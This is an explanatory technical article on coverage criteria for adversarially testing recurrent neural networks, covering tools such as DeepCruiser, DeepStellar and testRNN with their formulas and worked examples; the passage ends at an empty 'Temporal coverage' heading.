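# Coverage-guided adversarial testing of recurrent neural networks

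## Recurrent networks, adversarial inputs and test coverage

Coverage-guided adversarial testing of recurrent neural networks is a branch of software testing that looks for inputs on which a trained network fails. Testers record which parts of the network's internal behaviour their tests have exercised and search for inputs that exercise the rest. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which a training procedure sets from data, rather than on rules that a programmer writes. Many image-recognition networks are feedforward, meaning they take in the whole image at once and pass it through a fixed stack of layers to produce an answer. A recurrent network takes in one piece of its input at a time, such as a word or a short slice of sound, and carries information from each piece to the next. Researchers published the first coverage criterion for neural networks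 in 2017, with feedforward networks in mind, and the first criteria designed for recurrent networks in 2018.

### How a recurrent network reads a sequence

The information that passes from step to step sits in the hidden state, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers that usually starts at zero. At step $t$ the network combines the current piece of input, $x_t$, with the hidden state from the step before, $h_{t-1}$, and computes a new hidden state. *Depth-Gated LSTM* (2015) gives the plain version:

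$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hh}h_{t-1} + W_{xh}x_t)$$

The two $W$ terms are weight matrices, which stay the same at every step. The tanh function keeps each result between −1 and 1. Further layers turn $h_t$ into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The network passes through a sequence of states as it processes the input, and *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) treats this sequence as a trace of the network's behaviour over time. The phrases "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, but their traces differ from the first step on.

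Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the training signal tends to shrink to nothing or blow up as it passes back through many steps. The usual remedy is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, as its longer-term memory. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, define it with equations equivalent to these:

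$$
\begin{aligned}
q_t &= [h_{t-1},x_t]\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f\,q_t+b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i\,q_t+b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o\,q_t+b_o)\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c\,q_t+b_c)\\
c_t &= f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * \tilde{c}_t\\
h_t &= o_t * \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The square brackets join two vectors end to end, the $b$ terms are constants learned in training, and the asterisk multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $\tilde{c}_t$ holds candidate values, the new information that the network could add to its cell state. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ returns values between 0 and 1, so each gate is a vector of fractions. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state the network keeps, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new information it adds, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the updated cell state it passes to the hidden state.

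If one entry of the cell state is 0.8, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate value of −0.4 change it to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.52. An output gate of 0.5 then gives a hidden-state value of 0.5 × tanh(0.52), or about 0.24. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) describes the hidden state as fast, since every step recomputes it completely, and the cell state as slow, since the forget gate keeps part of the old value.

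The gated recurrent unit (GRU) serves the same purpose as the LSTM but has a simpler design, with two gates instead of three and no cell state. The reset gate controls how much of the old hidden state enters the calculation of a new candidate state. The update gate then mixes the old state and the candidate in proportions that sum to one, so a GRU, unlike an LSTM, cannot keep all of the old value and add all of the new one. The missing cell state is the most important difference for testing, because measurements defined on cell states cannot be applied to a GRU.

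### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is a slightly changed input that the network should handle like the original but gets wrong. The original is called the seed. The oracle is the rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure, and the test suite is the set of inputs on which a tester counts failures and coverage.

Suppose a network labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the seed is "I like this movie, it was fun", which it labels positive. The tester changes "movie" to "film". This doesn't change the reader's impression of the review, so the oracle can require the same label as before. If the label switches to negative, the new sentence is adversarial. If the tester had instead changed "fun" to "horrible", a switch to negative would be reasonable and wouldn't count as a failure.

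Suppose a speech seed is a recording of someone saying "this book is about science", and the tester adds faint background noise. The words have not changed, so the transcript shouldn't either. If the network transcribes a different sentence, the noisy recording is adversarial. A speech oracle needs some tolerance, since a transcript can be wrong by one letter or by every word. Du and colleagues count a test as failed when the transcript differs greatly from the expected one.

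Recordings and texts also differ in how small a change can be. A recording is a long list of numbers, and a tester can shift each of them by as little as they like. A text has no intermediate values between words such as "movie" and "film", so the smallest possible edit replaces a word or a character.

### Coverage and the fuzzing loop

Programmers used coverage criteria to decide which tests to run long before they tested neural networks. A coverage criterion specifies which parts of a program tests should exercise, and the coverage figure is the share of those parts that a test suite has exercised. The parts may be statements, branches (both outcomes of each "if") or whole paths through the program.

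*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the benefit of measuring coverage with a program whose faulty branch runs only when the input equals the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. If the input is a 32-bit number, a random test hits that value about once in 4.3 billion tries. A tester who looks only at results sees no failures, but one who also checks branch coverage sees that the branch has never run and knows to target it. Coverage is much weaker evidence that code is correct, because a line can run correctly on a thousand tests and still be wrong on the next one.

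Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically altered inputs, and coverage-guided fuzzing uses coverage to decide which of them to alter further. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe how this works on neural networks in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers. The fuzzer picks seeds from a collection of inputs and ranks them by promise. It alters one to make a new input, runs the network on it, and records the internal values and the output. The oracle checks the output. The fuzzer normally adds the new input to the seeds if it reached something no earlier input had, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out.

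DeepCruiser follows this pattern with audio recordings as seeds. It alters a recording and saves the result as a failing test if the network's transcript is badly wrong. If the transcript is correct, DeepCruiser keeps the altered recording for further edits only if it adds coverage. Keeping these recordings distinguishes the method from trying random changes, because one small edit to a seed may be too little to put the network in a rare state, while a further edit to a recording that already brings the network close to that state might be enough.

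A conventional adversarial attacker aims only to make the network's answer worse and changes the input in whatever direction does so, regardless of whether the change exercises anything new inside the network. Coverage guidance is based on the assumption, which the survey states explicitly, that exercising more of the network's internals raises the chance of finding an error.

### Neuron coverage

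To run the loop on a neural network a tester needs something to count, and lines of code will not do. The same few lines of arithmetic run for every input. Pei and colleagues found that on most of the systems they tested a single randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage while neuron coverage stayed below 10%. Neuron coverage was their replacement and the first coverage criterion for neural networks. A neuron is one of the small computing units that make up a layer, and it counts as covered once its output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. For a test suite $T$, a set of neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$:

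$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

In a toy network of eight neurons, a picture of a red car pushes the outputs of five neurons above zero, so neuron coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. Coverage stays the same if a second picture activates only those five neurons. If the second picture activates a sixth, coverage rises to 0.75, and a fuzzer would keep that picture.

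The criterion treats each neuron separately, but the example that Pei and colleagues use to motivate it depends on two neurons responding together. They imagine a network that mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" neuron and its "red" neuron both respond strongly, as they would to a picture of a clown. A test suite with one red car and one ordinary face would cover both neurons without ever activating them together. This omission loses some detail in a feedforward network, but it is more serious in a recurrent network because the output depends on the order of the states.

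Pei and colleagues tried the idea on fifteen networks for image classification, steering and malware detection, with 132,057 neurons in total. None of the networks was recurrent. Later researchers have also questioned how well coverage measures the quality of a test suite. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested transformers, the design behind current large language models, and found that erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than merely noisy ones.

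### Why neuron coverage transfers badly

The obvious way to apply neuron coverage to a recurrent network is to unroll it, that is, to write out one copy for each step and treat the chain of copies as one deep feedforward network. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) did this in a testing tool for self-driving cars, counting every neuron in every copy as a separate neuron.

Neuron coverage of an unrolled recurrent network depends on the length of the input. A layer of 100 neurons becomes 500 countable neurons on a five-word sentence and 3,000 on a thirty-word one, so 400 active neurons amount to 80% coverage in the first case and 13% in the second. A test suite that contains both sentences has no single denominator. A tester could cut or pad every input to the same length, but this would fix only the denominator. Du, Xie and colleagues point out in *DeepStellar* that a layer in a feedforward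 network has a fixed role in extracting features, while a layer in an unrolled recurrent network often does not keep the same role from one input to another. For example, the word "not" may appear at the second step of one sentence and the ninth step of the next. Because the unrolled copies share their weights, "neuron 12 at step 2" and "neuron 12 at step 9" are the same neuron counted twice, and a suite can gain coverage just by changing the positions of words.

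Du and colleagues reported in 2019 that their criteria helped them generate three times as many adversarial inputs as random testing did, and hundreds of times as many as neuron coverage did on the unrolled network. If the two ratios come from comparable runs, neuron coverage did far worse than random testing. The researchers were comparing a rival method with their own tool, so the exact ratios deserve less weight than which method did better.

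Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RNN-Test*, object to neuron coverage on different grounds. Convolutional networks, the standard feedforward design for images, mostly use an activation function with no upper limit. In an LSTM, each entry of the hidden state is the product of a gate between 0 and 1 and a tanh between −1 and 1, so it stays between −1 and 1. Several refinements of neuron coverage split each neuron's range of values into as many as a thousand sections and count the sections that tests reach. Guo and colleagues argue that the LSTM's narrow range limits the use of these refinements. This seems the weaker part of their case, because a range of width two can be divided into a thousand sections as easily as any other.

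Guo and colleagues' measurement on a working language model, which predicts the next word of a text, is harder to dismiss. The model had two LSTM layers unrolled over ten steps. They treated each layer's hidden-state vector at each step as one neuron, which left 20 units to cover. The smallest network in the DeepXplore experiments had 52. At a threshold of 0.5, at most four inputs covered all 20. Once a test suite includes those inputs, further tests cannot raise its coverage, and a fuzzer that keeps only inputs with new coverage discards every later input.

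Guo and colleagues searched for adversarial inputs on this model using only neuron coverage as a guide, and found none. But on a spelling-correction model, the same guidance produced inputs that lowered performance in 73.61% of cases.

The count of 20 also depends heavily on treating a whole vector as one neuron. If each vector held 200 numbers and a tester counted every number separately, the same model would have 4,000 units, and four inputs might well not cover them. The saturation result is therefore evidence against one way of applying neuron coverage to recurrent networks, and it might not apply to a finer count. The objections to unrolling would still apply, because a finer count also changes with the length of the input and ignores the order of states.

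### The tools built for recurrent networks

The 2025 survey lists criteria from only three tools made specifically for recurrent networks: DeepStellar, testRNN and RNN-Test. DeepCruiser came before all of them.

- In December 2018 Du and colleagues released DeepCruiser, which groups nearby hidden states into abstract states, counts the states and transitions that tests visit, and looks for transcription errors in a speech recogniser.
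- In June 2019 Huang and colleagues made public testRNN, which measures the values of an LSTM's gates and states and how they change over time; a second paper on it followed in November.
- DeepStellar came out in August 2019 from largely the same team as DeepCruiser, who rebuilt their model of states and transitions as a Markov chain (a table of how likely each state is to follow each other state) and extended the tests to image classification.
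- RNN-Test appeared in November 2019, with coverage criteria for hidden and cell states and a focus on networks whose output is itself a sequence, such as a sentence or a transcript.

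## Measuring coverage by grouping hidden states

DeepCruiser and DeepStellar avoid the problems of unrolling by measuring where the hidden state goes rather than which neurons are active at each step. A hidden state of 128 numbers is a point in 128-dimensional space, and a trace is a path through that space. The tester divides the space into cells, and coverage is the share of cells, or of moves between cells, that appear in the test suite's traces. Each cell counts once, regardless of the step at which the network enters it. The method needs only hidden states, so it works on GRUs as well as LSTMs.

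### Building the state model

To build DeepStellar's model, Du and colleagues first run the trained network on its training data and store the hidden state at every step. They mainly studied DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, using 193,284 training recordings. Each hidden state had 4,096 numbers in version 0.1.1 and 2,048 in version 0.3.0. They also trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with 128 numbers in its hidden state, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Storing the hidden states takes a lot of space. For DeepCruiser, Du and colleagues ran only a random fifth of the training data through DeepSpeech and still collected about 90 billion numbers.

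A grid over 4,096 dimensions would be useless, because cutting each dimension just once already gives $2^{4096}$ cells. The second step therefore reduces the dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the recorded vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The tester keeps the first $k$ directions. If $V_k$ is the matrix that has these directions as its columns, and $\bar{s}$ is the average recorded state, a hidden state $s$ becomes a list of $k$ numbers:

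$$z = V_k^{\top}(s-\bar{s})$$

The third step cuts each of the $k$ dimensions into $m$ equal intervals. With $lb_d$ and $ub_d$ as the lowest and highest values recorded on dimension $d$, and $i$ running from 0 to $m-1$, the intervals are:

$$e_i^d = \left[\,lb_d + i\cdot\frac{ub_d-lb_d}{m},\;\; lb_d+(i+1)\cdot\frac{ub_d-lb_d}{m}\right]$$

If the values on a dimension run from −2 to 3 and $m$ is 5, each interval is 1 wide, and a value of 0.4 falls in the interval from 0 to 1. Dividing all $k$ dimensions this way produces $m^k$ cells. Each cell is an abstract state that represents all the hidden states inside it. Omlin and Giles had already divided the state space of recurrent networks into regular grids in 1996, before these tools existed.

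The fourth step counts moves. Each time the network goes from one step to the next, its hidden state either crosses into another cell or stays where it is, and both count as transitions. Finally, the tester divides each count by the total number of moves out of the starting cell, writing $\hat{s}$ for an abstract state:

$$\Pr(\hat{s},\hat{s}') = \frac{\text{recorded moves from } \hat{s} \text{ to } \hat{s}'}{\text{all recorded moves out of } \hat{s}}$$

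The resulting table of probabilities is the Markov chain. Du and colleagues illustrate it with three traces that pass through four abstract states and make six different transitions:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $s_1$ | 1 |
| $s_1$ | $s_0$ | 0.25 |
| $s_1$ | $s_1$ | 0.25 |
| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | 0.25 |
| $s_1$ | $s_3$ | 0.25 |
| $s_3$ | $s_3$ | 1 |

No trace leaves $s_2$. The chain allows the path $s_0, s_1, s_0, s_1, s_3$ even if no training input produced it, because it records only single moves, without the moves that came before them. The network's next state depends on its exact hidden state and the next piece of input, and the chain includes neither.

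### States seen in training and states never seen

Training data usually reaches only some of the cells. On DeepSpeech 0.1.1 with $k=3$ and $m=10$, written (3,10), it reached 595 of the 1,000. Du and colleagues call the visited cells the major function region and the unvisited ones the corner-case region, and measure the two separately.

Basic state coverage looks at the visited cells. With $\hat{S}_M$ for the abstract states that training visited and $\hat{S}_T$ for those that the test suite $T$ visits, it is:

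$$\text{BSCov} = \frac{|\hat{S}_T\cap\hat{S}_M|}{|\hat{S}_M|}$$

A test that passes through $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the four-state example scores 3/4. If it also entered a cell that training never reached, the score would still be 3/4.

The basic version gives a cell that the network entered once in training the same importance as a cell it entered a million times. Weighted state coverage gives each cell a weight $w(\hat{s})$, which by default is the share of all recorded hidden states that fall in it:

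$$\text{WSCov} = \frac{\sum_{\hat{s}\in\hat{S}_T\cap\hat{S}_M} w(\hat{s})}{\sum_{\hat{s}\in\hat{S}_M} w(\hat{s})}$$

Basic and weighted state coverage can differ widely on the same tests. Du and colleagues took 100 recordings that DeepSpeech 0.1.1 transcribed correctly and measured them on the (3,10) grid. Basic state coverage was 67.9%, while weighted state coverage was 99.7% with the default weights, because the third or so of the cells that the recordings missed held only 0.3% of the training states. With inverted weights, which favour rarely visited cells, coverage fell to 3.0%. The default weights are useful for checking whether a suite resembles ordinary use, but a tester looking for neglected behaviour learns more from the basic or inverted version, since coverage with the default weights is already nearly full.

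For the corner-case region, Du and colleagues define the distance between two cells as the number of intervals separating them, added up over all dimensions:

$$\text{Dist}(\hat{s},\hat{s}')=\sum_{d=1}^{k}|I^d(\hat{s})-I^d(\hat{s}')|$$

Here $I^d(\hat{s})$ is the position of the cell's interval on dimension $d$. A cell at position 3 on one dimension and 7 on another is three steps from a cell at positions 4 and 9. Let $\hat{S}_{M^c}(i)$ be the set of unvisited cells whose nearest visited cell is exactly $i$ steps away. The $n$-step boundary coverage is then the share of unvisited cells within $n$ steps that the tests reach:

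$$n\text{-SBCov} = \frac{\left|\hat{S}_T\cap\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\hat{S}_{M^c}(i)\right|}{\left|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\hat{S}_{M^c}(i)\right|}$$

If 40 unvisited cells lie within three steps of the visited ones and a suite reaches two of them, its 3-step boundary coverage is 5%. The 100 correctly transcribed recordings scored 0.0% at both three and six steps. It's hard to say how bad a low score is, because some of these cells may be unreachable by any input, in which case no suite can score 100%.

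Which cells count as "never seen" also depends on how much of the training data the tester ran through the network. DeepCruiser's model was built from a fifth of it, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may not fully reflect how the trained network behaves. The remaining data would presumably have reached some of the cells counted as unseen.

### Counting transitions

State coverage is blind to order, since two suites can visit the same cells by quite different routes. Basic transition coverage applies the same ratio to moves, with $\hat{\delta}_M$ for the transitions seen in training and $\hat{\delta}_T$ for those the tests make:

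$$\text{BTCov}=\frac{|\hat{\delta}_T\cap\hat{\delta}_M|}{|\hat{\delta}_M|}$$

The test $s_0, s_1, s_2$ makes two of the six transitions in the example, so its transition coverage is 2/6, or 33%, while its state coverage is 75%. Adding a second test, $s_0, s_1, s_3$, would raise state coverage to 100% but transition coverage only to 3/6, or 50%. A suite that makes every transition, however, also visits every state.

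Weighted transition coverage replaces the count with a sum of weights:

$$\text{WTCov}=\frac{\sum_{(\hat{s},\hat{s}')\in\hat{\delta}_T\cap\hat{\delta}_M} w(\hat{s},\hat{s}')}{\sum_{(\hat{s},\hat{s}')\in\hat{\delta}_M} w(\hat{s},\hat{s}')}$$

By default, a transition's weight is its probability in the Markov chain. The move from $s_0$ to $s_1$ has weight 1 and the move from $s_1$ to $s_2$ has weight 0.25, for a total of 1.25. All six weights add up to 3, so the test's score is 1.25/3, or about 42%.

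The probabilities out of any one state sum to 1, so the denominator is the number of states that have an exit. A state that the network leaves a million times in training therefore counts as much as one it leaves once, which most readers would not expect from the word "weighted".

The published results don't fit this definition either. On DeepSpeech 0.1.1 at (6,20), Du and colleagues report that their 100 recordings had 1.7% basic state coverage and 5.1% weighted transition coverage. Under the formula, each covered state adds at most 1 to the numerator, so weighted transition coverage can exceed state coverage only if some states have no exit. A state without an exit must contain the end of some recording, and 193,284 recordings can account for at most 14% of the 1.37 million states. Weighted transition coverage could therefore be at most about 2%. The most likely explanation is that Du and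 colleagues weighted each transition by how often it occurred in the whole training data, as weighted state coverage does. Anyone who reimplements the criterion should say which weights they chose.

### Adding the input

DeepCruiser's earlier model also records what the network was reading when it made each move. It groups inputs in the same way as hidden states, so an abstract input $\hat{x}$ might be a set of similar slices of sound. The model is a Markov decision process, which has a separate set of transition probabilities for each input at each state:

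$$\Pr_{\hat{x}}(\hat{s},\hat{s}')=\frac{\text{recorded moves from } \hat{s} \text{ to } \hat{s}' \text{ on input } \hat{x}}{\text{all recorded moves out of } \hat{s} \text{ on input } \hat{x}}$$

Du and colleagues illustrate the decision process with the same four states. In the Markov chain, $s_1$ leads to each of the four states with probability 0.25. In the decision process, $s_1$ accepts two abstract inputs. The input $\hat{x}$ leads to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.5 each, and the other input, $\hat{x}'$, leads to $s_0$ or $s_1$. Much of the apparent randomness in the chain came from differences in the input.

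Two coverage criteria use this extra detail. Input space coverage asks how many of the inputs that each state accepted in training the tests have also tried there. With $\hat{X}_M(\hat{s})$ for the abstract inputs recorded at a state in training and $\hat{X}_T(\hat{s})$ for those in the tests:

$$\text{ISCov}=\frac{\sum_{\hat{s}\in\hat{S}_T\cap\hat{S}_M}|\hat{X}_T(\hat{s})|}{\sum_{\hat{s}\in\hat{S}_M}|\hat{X}_M(\hat{s})|}$$

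Weighted input coverage also asks where each input led. Its numerator adds up the probabilities of the moves that the tests made on each input, with $\hat{\delta}_T(\hat{s})$ for the states that the tests reached directly from $\hat{s}$:

$$\text{WICov}=\frac{\sum_{\hat{s}\in\hat{S}_T\cap\hat{S}_M}\;\sum_{\hat{x}\in\hat{X}_T(\hat{s})\cap\hat{X}_M(\hat{s})}\;\sum_{\hat{s}'\in\hat{\delta}_T(\hat{s})}\Pr_{\hat{x}}(\hat{s},\hat{s}')}{\sum_{\hat{s}\in\hat{S}_M}|\hat{X}_M(\hat{s})|}$$

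Suppose $s_0$ and $s_3$ accept one abstract input each. Since $s_1$ accepts two and $s_2$ accepts none, there are four state-input pairs to cover. The test $s_0, s_1, s_2$ uses the only input at $s_0$ and one of the two at $s_1$, so its input space coverage is 2/4. Its weighted input coverage is (1 + 0.5)/4, or 37.5%, because $\hat{x}$ can also lead from $s_1$ to $s_3$, a transition the test does not include.

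Neither full input space coverage nor full transition coverage guarantees the other. A suite can include both inputs at $s_1$ but reach only two of the four possible next states, and it can reach every next state without including every input, since two inputs may lead to the same state. Full weighted input coverage requires both. The formula for input space coverage has a small flaw. Its numerator includes inputs that were never paired with the state in training, so a suite with enough unusual inputs could score above 100%. Weighted input coverage avoids this by counting only pairs that occurred in training.

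It is an open question whether recording the input helps a tester find failures. DeepCruiser's experiments measured only basic state coverage, and DeepStellar dropped the input. In *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, a short paper on DeepStellar as a tool, Du, Xie and colleagues list two tasks for future work, which are putting inputs back on the transitions and finding a way to group inputs that vary continuously.

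### Comparing two traces

The same model gives a measure of how differently the network behaved on two inputs. Du and colleagues take the set of abstract states that each input visited and compute the Jaccard index, which is the size of the overlap divided by the size of the two sets combined. They do the same for transitions:

$$\text{STSim}(x,y)=\frac{|\hat{S}_x\cap\hat{S}_y|}{|\hat{S}_x\cup\hat{S}_y|}\qquad \text{TTSim}(x,y)=\frac{|\hat{\delta}_x\cap\hat{\delta}_y|}{|\hat{\delta}_x\cup\hat{\delta}_y|}$$

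The traces $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and $s_0, s_1, s_3$ share two of four states and one of three transitions, so their state similarity is 0.5 and their transition similarity is 0.33. Du and colleagues compared recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature" on a (3,5) grid. State similarity was 0.71 and transition similarity was 0.64, and the two paths through the space differed clearly only in their later parts.

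Two different traces can have a similarity of 1 because the index compares sets. It ignores how often the network visited a cell, and the state version also ignores order. Du and colleagues also used these measures to build a detector of adversarial inputs, but for choosing a coverage criterion, the similarities are mainly useful for checking the grid.

### Choosing k and m

Every coverage figure in this family depends on $k$ and $m$, and no theory says what they should be. Du and colleagues tried 13 combinations. To compare them on DeepSpeech, they made 10,000 slightly altered recordings from 100 seeds. For each altered recording they computed the similarity of its trace to the seed's trace, and the number of word edits separating the two transcripts. A useful grid should give low similarity where the transcript changed a lot and high similarity where it changed little, which shows up as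 a negative rank correlation. The correlation would be −1 if the two orderings were exact opposites and 0 if they were unrelated. For DeepSpeech 0.1.1, seven of the combinations came out as follows, with the number of possible cells added:

| $(k,m)$ | Possible cells | States visited in training | Transitions seen in training | Correlation, state similarity | Correlation, transition similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
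| (3,5) | 125 | 107 | 1,416 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| (3,10) | 1,000 | 595 | 13,643 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| (3,20) | 8,000 | 3,811 | 179,925 | −0.38 | −0.34 |
| (3,40) | 64,000 | 26,154 | 2,480,927 | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| (6,10) | 1 million | 65,550 | 2,567,944 | −0.54 | −0.47 |
| (6,20) | 64 million | 1,373,236 | 23,057,145 | −0.40 | −0.24 |
| (6,40) | 4.1 billion | 15,804,002 | 38,324,511 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The best grid, (6,10), is between the coarsest and the finest. Its correlation of −0.54 is moderate, so even there the trace is only a rough guide to what happens to the transcript. At (6,40) there is almost no correlation. The (3,40) and (6,10) grids have nearly the same number of transitions, but state similarity works much better with six coarsely divided dimensions than with three finely divided ones, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. On this network, at least, a tester who has to limit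 the number of cells should add dimensions before dividing each one more finely.

DeepCruiser illustrates both extremes with experiments on DeepSpeech 0.3.0. Du and colleagues made 100 altered versions of each of 100 recordings, with changes small enough that a listener should hear the same words. At (3,10), more than 90% of the altered recordings had a state similarity of at least 0.3 with their seeds, and more than 5% scored 0.9 or higher. Recordings in that top group add almost nothing to coverage, even if the network handles them differently. At (3,100), more than 85% scored 0.1 or lower, so most shared hardly any abstract states with a seed that sounds the same.

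Du and colleagues prefer the finer grid because it separates inputs more sharply, but this is a doubtful advantage for guiding a fuzzer. With a very coarse grid, the fuzzer discards altered recordings that put the network in a new state, because the cell already counts as covered. With a very fine grid, nearly every edit reaches a new cell, so the fuzzer keeps nearly everything and selects little better than at random. Some months later, the same team found that the correlation collapsed at (6,40), which suggests that most of the differences such a fine grid picks up are irrelevant to the transcript.

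Very fine grids also reduce the Markov chain to little more than a list of the training traces. On the MNIST network with an LSTM, the (3,10) grid had 632 visited states and 6,186 transitions, or about ten per state. The (6,40) grid had 194,765 states and 213,978 transitions, or 1.1 per state. When almost every state has only one outgoing transition, most probabilities in the chain are 1.

The grid also changes the coverage percentage. With the same network and the same 100 recordings, basic state coverage was 67.9% at (3,10), 13.7% at (6,10) and 1.7% at (6,20). A coverage percentage therefore means very little when reported without $k$ and $m$.

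The best setting also does not carry over from one network to another. On DeepSpeech 0.3.0, (6,10) was again the best for state similarity, at −0.62, but (6,40) still reached −0.40. For the MNIST LSTM, Du and colleagues checked whether similarity separated correctly classified images from adversarial ones, and went on to use much coarser grids of (2,5), (3,5) and (3,10). For a new network, it is sensible to repeat their check on a few thousand slightly altered inputs and pick the grid on which similarity best tracks changes in the output.

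### What the projection and the grid discard

Reducing 4,096 numbers to six discards a lot of information, and PCA keeps the directions in which the recorded states vary most, whether or not they affect the network's answers. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the first varying widely and the second staying close to zero, and the network labelled a review positive or negative by the sign of the second. PCA with $k=1$ would keep only the first number, so the states (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1) would share a cell for every value of $m$, even though they lead to opposite labels. Du and colleagues don't report how much of the variation their three or six dimensions retain. The correlation was better at (6,10) than at any three-dimensional setting, which suggests that the dimensions beyond the third carried information relevant to the transcript.

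Equal intervals also lose information because the lowest and highest recorded values set their width, so a few extreme states can widen the intervals until most ordinary states fall into a small number of cells. *DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) argues that a fixed grid combined with PCA may lose patterns in the states. Golshanrad and Faghih instead group hidden states by k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres where the data is dense and assigns each state to its nearest centre. In tests on MNIST and a set of eight spoken commands, they report better models than DeepStellar's. They judged quality by their own metrics, such as whether the final hidden states in a group have the same label, so the comparison favours their method, which they tuned with those metrics.

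*DeepSeer* (2023) describes a compromise that keeps PCA but replaces the grid with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the reduced states. Clusters follow the data better than equal intervals do, but they make it harder to recognise a state that training never reached. A grid has empty cells from the start, whereas every hidden state has a nearest cluster, however far away, so a tester who wants something like boundary coverage has to add a distance limit.

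Du and colleagues also chose the grid because they expected k-means and similar methods to scale poorly to the enormous sets of states that a speech recogniser produces. Finding a state's cell in the grid takes only a projection and $k$ comparisons with interval boundaries. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) keeps the number of abstract states small without fixing a grid in advance. Its method starts with every hidden state in one group and splits a group only when it needs to separate states that behave differently, adding one abstract state each time. The method aims to extract a small, readable machine from the network, so it adds detail only where the machine would otherwise be wrong. DeepStellar's grid cells, by contrast, are the same size everywhere, including in regions where the network's answer never changes.

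## Measuring coverage from gate and state values

testRNN and RNN-Test measure coverage without building a table of abstract states. testRNN reduces each step to a single number, such as the average of the forget gate, and counts how often tests push that number to unusual values or through unusual sequences. RNN-Test keeps every number in the hidden and cell states separate and records what each one has done at each step.

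### Reducing a step to one number

Huang and colleagues build testRNN's criteria from two summaries. One is the average of the forget gate, where $|f_t|$ is the number of entries in the gate:

$$\xi_t^{f}=\frac{1}{|f_t|}\sum_{j} f_t(j)$$

A gate of (0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4) has an average of 0.7, which means that the network keeps roughly 70% of its old cell state at that step. The other summary adds up the positive and the negative entries of the hidden state separately, then takes the size of their total:

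$$\xi_t^{+}=\sum_{h_t(j)>0} h_t(j)\qquad \xi_t^{-}=\sum_{h_t(j)<0} h_t(j)\qquad \xi_t^{h}=\left|\xi_t^{+}+\xi_t^{-}\right|$$

The change from one step to the next is:

$$\Delta\xi_t^{h}=\left|\xi_t^{+}-\xi_{t-1}^{+}\right|+\left|\xi_t^{-}-\xi_{t-1}^{-}\right|$$

Suppose a hidden state of four numbers goes from (0.6, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4) to (0.8, 0.3, −0.1, −0.5). The positive sum rises from 0.7 to 1.1 and the negative sum stays at −0.6, so the measured change is 0.4. The absolute changes in the four numbers add up to 1.0, but some of them cancel out in the sums. The summary $\xi_t^h$ loses even more information, because a total of 2 and a total of −2 give the same value. PCA would normally distinguish two such states if they differed along one of the main directions in the data.

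Raw sums are hard to compare between networks, since a longer hidden state tends to have larger sums. Huang and colleagues therefore rescale each summary using the lowest and highest values that the training data produced over the steps under test:

$$N_m(\xi)=\frac{\xi-\min}{\max-\min}$$

If the forget gate's average ranged from 0.55 to 0.75 in training, a rescaled value of 0.8 corresponds to an average of 0.71. Huang and colleagues say that a rescaled input-gate value of 1 means the network adds all the new information to its memory. This is true only if the raw average reached 1 in training. Otherwise, a rescaled value of 1 just means that the gate was as open as it ever was on the training data.

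### Boundary and step-wise coverage

Boundary coverage is the share of steps at which some test pushes a summary to an extreme value. Huang and colleagues allow a high threshold $\alpha_{\max}$ and a low threshold $\alpha_{\min}$ at each step, but in their experiments they use only the high one, set to 0.8, and apply it to the forget gate. For a test suite $T$ and steps $t_1$ to $t_2$, this gives:

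$$\text{BC}=\frac{\left|\{t : N_m(\xi_t^{f}(x))\ge\alpha_{\max}\text{ for some }x\in T\}\right|}{t_2-t_1+1}$$

Their digit network reads a 28-row MNIST image from top to bottom, one row per step. They test steps 4 to 24, where the digit usually lies, which gives 21 conditions. Two tests that open the forget gate wide at steps 10 and 15 give a boundary coverage of 2/21, or about 10%. Adding the low threshold would double the conditions to 42.

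Step-wise coverage uses large changes in the hidden state instead, with a threshold $\alpha_{SC}$ of 0.6:

$$\text{SC}=\frac{\left|\{t : N_m(\Delta\xi_t^{h}(x))\ge\alpha_{SC}\text{ for some }x\in T\}\right|}{t_2-t_1+1}$$

Huang and colleagues found that, in a film-review network, words such as "like", "horrible" and "fun" caused larger changes than "movie", "really" and "had". A step therefore tends to count as covered when a test has an important input at that step.

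Both criteria have a separate condition for each step, so a suite can gain coverage just by moving a word, as with unrolling. This matters less for images of digits, where row 12 is always near the middle, than for film reviews, where a strong word can appear anywhere. Reviews also vary in length, so Huang and colleagues pad them to 500 steps with zeros at the start and test only steps 400 to 500. Step 450 is then 50 words before the end, which doesn't correspond to any particular part of the review.

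### Temporal coverage

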